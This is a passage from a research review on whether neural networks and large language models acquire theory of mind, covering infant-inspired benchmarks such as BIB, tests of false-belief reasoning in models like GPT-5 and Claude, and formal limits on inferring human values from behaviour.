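Hein and Diepold looked at the frames their network predicted, which show a much weaker grasp of keys than its scores suggest. The network usually predicted that the key would vanish on the agent's first step, before the agent had picked it up. In 47% of cases, it included the key's location among the places the agent might step first, although the key was mostly far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end of the trial, even though nobody had used the key.

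These mistakes follow from the training episodes. The agent always starts out trapped next to the key, so its first step always takes it to the key. The barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches the object. The training data therefore fit the description "the key vanishes at the start and the barrier vanishes towards the end" as well as they fit "the key opens the barrier".

Li and colleagues found a similar error in their network, which predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. They think the network had linked the fading to the number of frames that had passed. The agent travels farther in the test, so the barrier stays up longer than the network predicts.

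Hein and Diepold also trained simple linear models to read the positions of the agent, goal, key and lock from their network's internal activity. The models worked increasingly well in deeper layers. So the network had learned to track the main things in the scene, which HBToM's designers had to specify, but it had not learned what the key did.

### IRENE's variants

Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on every combination of BIB's four kinds of training episode to find out which kinds help. The results also raise doubts about what the scores measure.

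Training only on episodes with a single object, which contain no keys, gave the best average on the key tasks, 87.0%. Training on all four kinds of episode gave 71.5%. The network trained without keys still scored 75.8% when a barrier blocked the object, the version meant to require understanding keys. Bortoletto and colleagues explain the high average partly by a simple rule, "go straight to the object", which gives the right answer when the barrier is missing or out of the way. That rule can't fully explain the score when the barrier blocks the object.

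The multiple-agent scores are just as unstable. Of the 15 combinations, 12 gave scores between 49% and 56%, and the other three gave about 75% or more. Training on the preference and change-of-agent episodes gave 80.4%. Adding the key episodes reduced this to 51.4%, and adding the single-object episodes as well raised it to 74.9%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the drop to the key episodes having nothing to do with multiple agents, but this doesn't explain the recovery. A network that had reliably learned that different agents want different things should not lose this when key episodes are added to its training.

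Changing IRENE's parts had equally large effects. Replacing the transformer with an older kind of recurrent network reduced the multiple-agent score to chance. Another variant kept only the graph's local links, which connect things on neighbouring squares.

| Variant of IRENE | Preference | Multiple agents | Old detour repeated | Equal duration | Efficient against inefficient agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
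| Full network (as in the table of variants) | 48.5 | 79.4 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Local links only | 49.8 | 98.2 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 99.7 |
| Distant links only | 50.7 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 83.6 |

The local variant was nearly perfect at assigning more surprise to a detour by an efficient agent than to one by an inefficient agent. But an efficient agent's detour should be surprising only if the observer predicted a shorter route. The variant's scores of 31.7% and 37.6% on the ordinary efficiency tests show that it usually predicted the detour, so it must have told the two cases apart in some other way.

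BIB's design allows this. In both endings of that task the agent takes an inefficient path, and only the familiarization trials differ. In those trials, a barrier stands in the efficient agent's way but not in the inefficient agent's. A network whose errors are generally larger after it has seen barriers would pass. The multiple-agent task has a similar problem. In both endings an agent goes to the object that the familiar agent used to avoid, but in one it is the familiar agent and in the other it is a new agent. A network that simply makes smaller errors for new agents would score well, even if it had not learned what the familiar agent preferred.

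This may well be what IRENE does, since it scored at chance on preferences, and connecting preferences to particular agents requires detecting preferences first. But IRENE might detect a preference when the objects change places throughout familiarization, as in the multiple-agent task, and miss it when they stay roughly where they are until the test, as in the preference task. To help settle this, researchers could show IRENE scenes from the multiple-agent task in which a familiar agent chooses either its usual object or the other one.

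Physics tests for video models have the same problem. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that existing tests usually combine a model's errors over large parts of the picture or long stretches of time, so a high score may be unrelated to the impossible event. It instead marks where and when the evidence of the violation appears and measures the error only there. BIB could similarly measure surprise at the step where the agent first turns towards the wrong object or begins a needless detour.

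### Does the input contain a prior?

The file labels the moving pentagon as an agent, so IRENE doesn't have to learn that it is one. The graph also encodes which objects are next to each other or in line. An infant watching the same display is given neither the label nor these relations. Both are inductive biases, and the results with local and distant links show that they matter a great deal.

IRENE's built-in assumptions are about objects and space, and don't amount to a rational-agent prior. Its graph records which agents and objects are next to each other. It contains no goals, action costs or preference for short routes, so IRENE had to learn about those from the agents' movements. The built-in assumptions are more specific than the convolution in an image-recognition network, but closer to that than to HBToM's planner.

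The graph did not help much with preferences either. The video transformer worked from pixels and scored 80.8%, compared with IRENE's 48.5%. But the video transformer also has a built-in bias. To save memory, Hein and Diepold made it keep only the patches that change between frames, which directs its attention to whatever moves. In BIB this is nearly always the agent, plus the barrier in the key episodes. Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a similar bias into their computer model of infant learning by giving it a detector for "movers". This bias could plausibly explain the video transformer's better preference score, though nobody has shown that it does, and it would be a much smaller addition than a planner.

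These results fit fairly well with the position of Botvinick and colleagues, who accept generic biases. They fit less well with Sutton's stricter position, because small changes to the networks' structure determined whether they scored at chance or near-perfectly. Sutton could answer that such choices matter most when data are scarce.

### How closely the networks match infants

Stojnić and colleagues compared Gandhi and colleagues' three networks with their 11-month-olds. The networks' distances from the infants ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, all greater than that of a model that never registers surprise (0.143), though the distance measure favors weak reactions. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their finding about goals is more useful. The infants expected the agent to go to its usual object, while the simple network predicted that it would go to its usual place and the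 other two made no clear prediction.

Two later networks pass both of the tasks that the infants passed. The video transformer scores about 81% on preferences and 98% on efficient agents, and Li and colleagues' transformer scores 74% and at least 96%. So a small network with no planner and no innate knowledge of agents can learn, from watching, the two expectations that BIB demonstrated in babies. The babies still needed far less exposure to the display itself. They saw eight familiarization trials, whereas the video transformer trained for about 18 hours on tens of thousands of episodes.

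Bortoletto and colleagues say that IRENE's expectations generally match the infants' on four tasks: inaccessible goals, efficient agents, inefficient agents and keys. But the infants showed no reliable preference on three of these, so there was little for IRENE to match. IRENE also fails the preference task, where the infants did have an expectation. It therefore matches 11-month-olds less closely than the video transformer does, despite scoring better elsewhere.

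The video transformer's surprise score was slightly higher when an inefficient agent took a detour than when an efficient agent did, which counts as an error on BIB. Hein and Diepold found that the network's lower layers respond differently to the two agents, but the difference almost disappears in the higher layers, so the network treats both agents in much the same way. They suspect that the small remaining difference arises because the network was never trained on an inefficient agent.

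They regard this as closer to the infants, though the evidence that infants expect efficiency by default is weak. The network does show how such a default could arise without being innate. Every agent in its training data was efficient, and it still predicted efficient action from an agent that had just acted inefficiently eight times in a row. It had learned a version of the rational-agent prior that persisted despite contrary evidence. If infants have the same default, they could have learned it too, although they see far more clumsy and aimless movement than the network did.

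### Several agents at once

The follow-up to BIB adds eight tasks in which agents imitate, help, hinder or mislead each other, and twelve kinds of training episode. Li and colleagues tested only their own transformer on the new tasks, because most earlier models can follow only one agent or need task-specific knowledge.

Two of the tasks are about beliefs. An agent learns that its favourite object is in one of two rooms. A second agent then moves the object to the other room, and the first agent either sees this or is away. If it saw the move, it should go to the new room, and if not, to the old one. The transformer scored 97.5% when the agent had seen the move and 2.4% when it had not. Together, these scores show that the network expected the agent to go wherever the object really was.

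The network scored 60.7% on the task where an agent should approach another agent that had helped it, and 58.3% on the task where it should avoid one that had hindered it. It scored between 39% and 54% on the four remaining tasks. Two of those adapt Woodward's comparison of a hand with a rod to test whether the network attributes a goal to a shape that starts moving by itself but not to one that something else has pushed.

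The helping and hindering scores may understate what the network has learned. Surprise here is the error in predicted pixels, so the network can predict the goal correctly and still produce a large error. In one example, it correctly predicted which agent the main agent would approach but drew the main agent arriving at the wrong corner. IRENE's scores, by contrast, may overstate what it has learned.

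### Small networks, narrow data

Supporters of the scaling view can reply that the networks that failed these tests were tiny. The video transformer has 772,162 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the two cloning networks have 925,666 and 986,306. All their training data about agents also came from one artificial world, and neither benchmark was meant to provide all the training a network would need. These tests therefore provide little evidence about what a large network could learn from a large and varied body of data.

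The reply is fair, but more of the same data would not have fixed the clearest errors. In BIB's training episodes the key is always beside the agent, so the network could learn a rule that the key vanishes on the first step, whether it saw 4,000 episodes or four million. As with the dot and the wall, two descriptions fit everything the learner has seen. More data helps only if some of it fits only one of them, for example by showing keys at different distances or agents that walk past a key without using it. Hein and Diepold recommend using more realistic data with more diverse agents, and letting the network act on its surroundings and see what happens.

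A larger network might not have been enough either. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested networks on a version of Woodward's experiment made from icons. Living actors, such as a girl, follow an object when it changes places, while lifeless ones, such as a suitcase, return to the same location. One network received a label for each actor, "animate" or "inanimate", and an otherwise identical network did not. Both used BERT, a language model whose standard version has about 110 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as the networks tested on BIB.

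With 320 training sequences, the network with labels reached 100% accuracy and the one without reached about 80%, which rose to 87% with 1,280 sequences. In a harder version, the networks saw an actor make one choice and then had to predict its next choice between two new objects. The first choice was enough to determine the answer, but the network without labels reached only 65% with new actors.

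Treger and Ullman conclude that a concept learned early makes later learning faster and more general. They stress that the labels meant nothing to the network at first. But the labels perfectly matched the rule that generated the answers, so the network that received them had very little left to learn. The experiment confirms that supplying the right distinction saves data, which is consistent with the scaling view. It compares only two amounts of data, both very small, so it can't show whether more data would have let the network without labels catch up.

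ToMnet's results suggest a more promising way to supply a prior through training. Its predictions depended on the population of agents it was trained on, and when trained on a mixture of populations, it learned to recognize which kind of agent it was watching. An engineer could therefore train a BIB network on many kinds of agents, including careless ones, and on many arrangements of keys and walls. If the network learned to tell careless agents from careful ones, it would have acquired roughly what HBToM's designers wrote in by hand.

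Training a network on simulated agents would not remove the designers' assumptions, because someone still has to decide how the agents behave. If a planner generates their behavior, with some random errors added, the network will learn to predict planners that make random errors. People's mistakes are far from random, so a network meant to model people also needs to learn from records of what people do.

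## Tests of large pretrained models

Supporters of the scaling view would rather test large pretrained models than the small networks built for BIB. A large language model has billions of parameters and learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Many newer ones, called reasoning models, have also been trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Some also accept pictures and video. Their designers don't build in a planner or a rule about goals, so any ability these models have to reason about other minds is learned.

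### Games against an adaptive opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding recent comparison with people. It tested four language models and 251 people on two strategy games. In one, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player does better by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when it doesn't. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so a player with a fixed habit did badly.

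The table shows the average payoff per round. In the last column, the model first had to predict the employer's choice, and its move was the best reply to that prediction.

| Player | Ordinary instructions | Asked to predict first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.55 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

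GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 chose to work in only 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, so both shirked almost regardless of what the employer did.

Asking for a prediction helped all three weaker models, but better prediction can't fully explain the gains. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance, yet Gemini's payoff rose by more than half. Groups that changed their move more often tended to earn more, so Gemini may have gained simply because it stopped repeating the same move.

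The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z because language models favour certain words. The opponents were programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps deep about the other player. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three. It did better against more sophisticated opponents, while people did slightly worse.

This is good evidence that a learned model can use its expectations about another player to choose its own actions, which answering questions about a story doesn't require. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, since its instructions listed the earlier moves, while people had three seconds to choose and saw each result for one second. The games also provide little evidence about goal attribution, because the player already knows from the rules what the opponent wants. Sohail and colleagues used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and stronger models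 have appeared since.

### Stories with small changes

Earlier research mostly used false-belief stories, in which a character doesn't know that something has changed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the main results in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Michal Kosinski (2024) had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a wide range of existing tests. It did as well as people on false beliefs and better than them on irony, though many of these tests were probably in its training data.

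GPT-3.5 passed many standard false-belief stories, but in 2023 Tomer Ullman found that it failed when he changed them so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn.

Reasoning models now handle most such changes. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's principles, two for each of seven alterations, because newer models might have trained on the originals. A model earned full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half marks for coming close or correcting itself. The table's last column covers two alterations that depend on what a character can see. In one, a container is transparent,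 and in the other, an object lies on top of something instead of inside it.

| Model | Other ten stories | Four stories about what is visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% |

In one of the ten stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer, citing the fact that Jake had packed the box. de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. The difference between the two versions of Claude fits this explanation, though percentages based on so few stories are rough.

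The four remaining stories are harder to interpret. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer is that Adu would see the flower lying on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the reader has to picture the scene. Keller and Eisenmann describe a supporting result from Pi and colleagues (2025), in which many errors on Ullman's stories disappeared when the text spelled out physical implications, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. On this view, the models could track beliefs but didn't work out what the character would see.

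Another possibility is that models have learned to expect a false belief whenever a story resembles the famous test. De Haan and colleagues reprint benchmark scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025, and some of them suggest this. ParaphrasedToMi is a set of reworded stories about moved objects, in which the character sometimes has missed the move and sometimes knows about it.

| Model | Character has a false belief | Character has a true belief |
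| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A model that always named the object's old location would get every false-belief question right and nearly every true-belief question wrong, and o3-mini came fairly close to this pattern. The reasoning models' near-perfect scores on false beliefs therefore partly reflect a bias toward the old location. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may not have this bias. The new stories by de Haan and colleagues could test this if they included versions in which the character plainly watches the move.

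The same collection includes MMToM-QA, the questions about people looking for things in an apartment. The models did worse on questions about goals than on questions about beliefs. At medium effort, o1 answered 94% of the belief questions and 60% of the goal questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 75% and 40%. The famous false-belief test may therefore test what these models do best, which matters to anyone interested in values. Hybrids with inverse planning have since done far better on MMToM-QA.

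### One theory or many rules

A high score on a theory-of-mind test can come from a single model of how minds produce actions or from many separate rules that happen to give the right answers. Lake and colleagues expected the difference to show when the setting changes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two imaginary worlds that had the same logical structure.

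In the first, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is inside and likes or dislikes each fruit. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents and recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each container. If Jason is rational, he should walk to the basket only when he believes that the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and that the basket has something better. The test puts into words the trade-off between effort and reward that Liu, Ullman and colleagues studied in ten-month-olds.

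GPT-4o's predictions matched this planner more closely than they matched simpler versions that left out Jason's beliefs, tastes or effort. The test was fairly easy, because the planner chooses the box in 85% of cases. But GPT-4o's predictions also matched the planner more closely than they matched a rule that always chose the box, so GPT-4o had sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room.

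In the second world, the character is at a film festival and can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or wait 90 minutes for another. Film genres replace the fruit, and waiting replaces walking. If GPT-4o had one general model of wants, beliefs and costs, its answers in one world should predict its answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
| --- | --- |
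| The character's action | .48 |
| The character's beliefs | .78 |
| The character's desires | .18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | .39 |

The correlation of .18 for desires is the most worrying result for a value learner. The worlds might differ in more than their wording, but that difference seems too small to explain this result. Someone who would walk 50 steps for a better snack might not wait an hour and a half for a better film, which could explain some of the mismatch in predicted actions.

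Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's forward predictions were consistent with its inverse inferences. If it infers from Jason's choice that he likes oranges, it should predict the same choice for someone who likes oranges. Its answers were often inconsistent, even within one world. HBToM can't be inconsistent in this way because it calculates its inferences from its predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. This is convincing for the answers they recorded, but they read off the probability of each answer directly and gave the model no room to work through the problem. When Gelpí and colleagues broke a similar problem into steps, GPT-4o did the final calculation as well as an ordinary program. So the model may reason consistently when it takes the steps one at a time but not when it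 answers at once. Muchovej and colleagues tested a version from May 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Repeating their test on a current reasoning model would be cheap and informative.

### Looking inside the models

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models use the same internal parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony). Across 48 open models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at .68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did.

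Then they searched 20 of these models for units (single values in the network's internal activity) that respond differently to stories about minds than to similar stories without them. For instance, in one story somebody moves a man's keys while he is out, and in its counterpart a printed bus timetable has gone out of date. They switched off the units with the biggest difference, at most 1% of the total, and compared this with switching off an equal number of the least responsive units.

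Removing the selected units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics tasks, as the idea of shared machinery predicts. But the effect on theory of mind was 0.25 on the scale of the study's statistical model, only 0.06 larger than the effect of removing the least responsive units, which therefore did about three-quarters as much damage. The study also did not show that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability. Accuracy fell similarly on tests of entity tracking, which means remembering where things are as a story goes on. The shared machinery could therefore be a general record of who and what is where, which is needed to follow any story. The evidence is suggestive at best, and it comes from models of up to 72 billion parameters that newer open models have overtaken.

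### How the ability develops in training

A few developers publish copies of a model saved at many points in its training, and these show when an ability appears. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used two such families, Olmo2 and Pythia. They gave each saved copy 192 short stories and compared the probabilities of two endings. In one story, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The last sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", is left for the model to complete with "garage" or "fridge".

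The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo2 model did not improve either, despite having plenty of training text. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, late in training, so the ability needed both size and data, as the scaling view predicts.

However, on false beliefs, the two models beat chance only when the last sentence contained "thinks". When it said only that David went to get the wine, they usually predicted that he would go to the fridge. Later training to follow instructions improved the larger model's performance, but the word still affected its answers.

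Rivière and colleagues then asked about Marta, who knows where the wine is because she moved it. Given "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the larger model favoured the garage. It seems to have learned that "thinks" often introduces a mistake, as it does in many stories, and applied this to someone who could not be mistaken. It could usually identify where the wine was at the start and at the end, but could not reliably identify who had put it in the garage, although the right answer about David's belief should depend on that.

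This looks more like a collection of partly connected cues than a single theory. But 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the researchers chose these models because their saved copies are public, not because they are the best available. The reasoning models in de Haan and colleagues' tests made far fewer mistakes, though their errors on moved objects seem related to this one.

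### Goals in pictures and videos

Infants don't read stories, so a closer comparison would have a model watch someone move. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) partly did this in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They tested 230 models on 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities from developmental psychology. The table gives accuracy in percent for people and for two of the best-known models. Newer models have since surpassed both.

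| Ability | People | o1 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing what others want | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.2 |
| Knowing what others see | 92.0 | 55.2 | 43.1 |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.1 | 57.0 | 52.9 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Using tools | 91.9 | 98.2 | 96.9 |

Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that models lack the core knowledge people have from early childhood and do well only on abilities that develop later. For understanding goals, this conclusion depends on how they classified the ability. They follow a scheme based on Jean Piaget's stages, which puts understanding intentions in the last stage, with abstract reasoning, whereas Spelke counts an understanding of goals as core knowledge. If Spelke is right, the models already match people on one of the earliest abilities.

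The researchers report that larger models did even worse at knowing what others see, and that most of the early abilities improved little with size. These findings directly challenge the scaling view, but the results may contain an error. Six of the eight reasoning models in the main table show the reverse of o1's pattern. QVQ-72B, for example, scores 83% on what others see and 31% on what others want. Yet the researchers write that reasoning models do worse than ordinary ones on what others see. The columns for some models may be in the wrong order, so the trend with size is hard to trust until someone checks.

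They also altered the images in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct, much as Ullman had changed stories. Hardly any model did equally well on both versions. GPT-4o and some others did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered ones. So models might score well on questions about what others want partly because the scenes look familiar.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test that is closer to the work of an actual assistant. The test's designers collected 3,477 first-person recordings from 348 people whose goals they knew, and a model had to infer each person's goal from the recording. People chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best model 84%. Larger models did significantly better, as the scaling view predicts. When models had to suggest goals without a list, only 55% of their suggestions were relevant. This is a serious limitation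 because an actual assistant gets no list.

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) has the test most like the infant displays. Two trapezoids move among coloured circles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has to judge what each trapezoid is trying to do and whether the two are friends or opponents. The instructions describe the trapezoids as creatures and list all 36 possible goals, such as taking an object to a landmark or keeping the other creature away from it. An infant gets no such list and has to decide for itself that a shape is an agent.

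### Failures of sight

When a model misjudges a moving shape, the error may lie in how it interprets the agent or in how it perceives the shape's path. Recent results make misperception a likely cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and similar questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

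The 73% figure depends partly on the choice of questions, because Kelly and colleagues looked for ones where a failure would be surprising. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses across 2,876 items, including ones on visual tracking. It excludes ambiguous questions so that errors would reflect poor perception. *BabyVision* (2026) reports a large gap between models and people on visual skills that appear before language.

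If a current model failed the wall experiment on film, the failure alone would be weak evidence about its understanding of agents. To tell whether the problem was vision or reasoning about agents, researchers could present the same scene as a video, as a list of positions and as a description in words. A model that passes with the list but fails with the video has a problem with vision, while one that fails all three probably doesn't predict that agents will act efficiently. The list is worth including because, among the small networks trained on BIB, the one that worked from positions failed on different tasks from the ones that worked from pixels.

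Poor sight can't explain all the failures, because most models also failed De Haan and colleagues' stories about visible objects, which contained no pictures. Working out what another person can see takes some knowledge of both space and minds, and current evidence doesn't show which of the two the models lack.

### A parallel from physics

A similar dispute about physical knowledge has moved further towards the scaling view. Infants are surprised when a solid object vanishes, and researchers have used violation of expectation to test networks for the same reaction. In 2022, Piloto, Weinstein, Battaglia and Botvinick reported success with a network that learned from videos but had an object-based structure. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, reported that physical expectations can arise from general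 training on ordinary video. However, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* argues that watching may not be enough. If expectations about objects can come from video, expectations about agents might too. But agents are a harder case, because a falling cup does much the same thing every time, while two people in the same kitchen may do opposite things because of different desires that the video doesn't record.

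### What human writing gives away

The main objection to using language models as evidence for the scaling view is that their training text was written by people who have a theory of mind and often explain behavior in terms of it. A novelist might write that a woman crossed the street because she wanted to avoid her brother, which gives the reader the action, the goal and the connection between them. Someone watching her would see only the action. Language models may therefore have absorbed an understanding of agents from people who already had it, which does not show that a learner could discover it by watching.

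The objection is right about discovery. Treger and Ullman's experiment with labelled actors shows how much such labels can help, and words like "wants" and "thinks" are similar labels for things that nobody can see. The Olmo2 models' dependence on "thinks" suggests that they used such labels heavily.

The objection matters less to an engineer, though. Sutton wants general methods to learn from data, and human writing is data. If a model can learn a working theory of mind from books, nobody has to program one, even though it ultimately comes from people. The model can also do more than repeat what it has read. GPT-5 adapted to opponents in a game played with meaningless letters, over sequences of moves that no book contains. ToMnet and the video transformer also learned to expect efficient movement without any text, though from artificial agents that behaved much more regularly than people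 do.

A model trained on descriptions of behaviour may learn people's mistaken explanations for it, whereas a hand-written planner makes different mistakes. For example, people give flattering reasons for what they do and overlook the role of habit.

Two experiments would help settle how much the writing contributes. Researchers could train a language model on text with the words for mental states removed, and see whether it still predicts what characters will do. Or they could train a video model on silent recordings of people and test it on scenes like those in AGENT. If the video model passed, the objection would be much weaker.

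### How much data, and of what kind

Language models also need far more words than children do. Rivière and colleagues report that models first performed above chance after training on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day would hear about 900 million words in 80 years.

| Listener | Words heard at 30,000 a day |
| --- | --- |
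| Infant of 107 days | 3.2 million |
| Child of four, when many begin to pass false-belief tests | 44 million |
| Adult of 80 | 876 million |

A hundred times the adult's total would be almost 90 billion words. The three-month-olds who looked longer at a needless reach had heard only a few million words and understood hardly any of them, so babies don't get this expectation from descriptions of behaviour.

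This large difference supports the core-knowledge view's claim about efficiency, but the comparison counts only words. The babies also had over 960 waking hours of sights, sounds and touch, during which people acted on the same things the babies could see. A language model has to infer what a room is like from sentences about it. It may need so much text partly to learn what rooms, bags and fridges are like, and not only to learn about minds. The failures with transparent containers suggest that models still have not fully learned what such objects are like.

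A system that learns someone's values also needs two kinds of data, one about people in general and one about that particular person. Learning about people in general happens once, and an engineer can use billions of words for it. The system then has to learn what a particular person wants from the few actions that person takes. A trained model can need a lot of general data and still learn about an individual from little behaviour, as ToMnet did with new agents and LAIP did with the restaurants. A pretrained model may therefore need little more behaviour from each new person than a model with a built-in planner, however much training it needed.

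## Formal results: what behaviour alone cannot reveal about values

A model that could predict exactly what any person will do next might still be useless as a value learner, a system that infers what people want so that it can help them get it. A value learner also has to distinguish actions that serve the person's wishes from those that are habits or mistakes.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from choices, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both fields also have methods that only summarize or copy behaviour. These methods don't assume that people are rational, but they are less reliable when circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it, so past sales reveal little about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham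 and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to calculate how buyers would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off. A model that only predicts sales can't support that conclusion, because whether people are better off depends on what they value.

### Tea nine times in ten

A person who can have tea or coffee takes tea nine times in ten. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of tea are exp(beta × gap), where the gap is the value of tea minus the value of coffee. The odds here are 9 to 1, so

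beta × gap = ln 9 = 2.20

The choices fix only this product, and many combinations of beta and gap give it.

| Beta | Gap | Predicted share of tea | Drink the person prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.20 | 90% | Tea |
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 90% | Tea |
| −1 | −2.20 | 90% | Coffee |

The last row describes someone who prefers coffee but usually picks the drink they like less. Observing another thousand choices would not rule out this absurd-sounding explanation, because every row predicts the next choice equally well. An assistant that has to bring the right drink still needs to know which row is true.

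Observing the person in new situations doesn't help either. Suppose the kettle is upstairs, and the person now takes tea only half the time. With beta at 1, the climb must have a value of −2.20, which exactly cancels the advantage of tea. With beta at −1, the climb must have a value of +2.20, which means the person prefers coffee, enjoys stairs and chooses against both preferences.

The first two rows differ only in units, because halving beta and doubling every value changes nothing else. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the wrong beta still ranks every course of action correctly, provided both its beta and the true one are positive. The units would matter if an assistant had to choose one drink for two people and weigh how much each cares. Getting the sign of beta wrong is far worse, because it reverses the whole ranking.

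### Planner-reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend this problem well beyond the Boltzmann rule. They describe a person as a planner-reward pair. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's rationality, biases and carelessness. A pair is compatible with the person if

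p(R) = π

where π, the policy, specifies what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Further observation therefore can't add anything.

Every possible reward function is compatible with the policy π, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. Therefore, whatever an assistant does, there is a compatible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

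Three compatible pairs are especially simple:

| Pair | Reward | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No reward | 0 for everything | Follows π regardless of the reward |

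All three accounts predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but they are poor guides to helping that person. If the first is right, someone who misses a train wanted to miss it. If the second is right, a helpful assistant should prevent everything the person does. If the third is right, the person has no wishes, so there is nothing to help with.

Another pair produces the same behaviour as the true pair. In it, every reward has the opposite sign, and the planner is the same except that it reverses the signs back before planning, so the two reversals cancel. The person in the last row of the tea table is an example.

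### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

It is tempting to dismiss these pairs as contrived. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, and a learning system could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
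2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing a pair also takes very little code, so the true pair and its twin are about equally simple.

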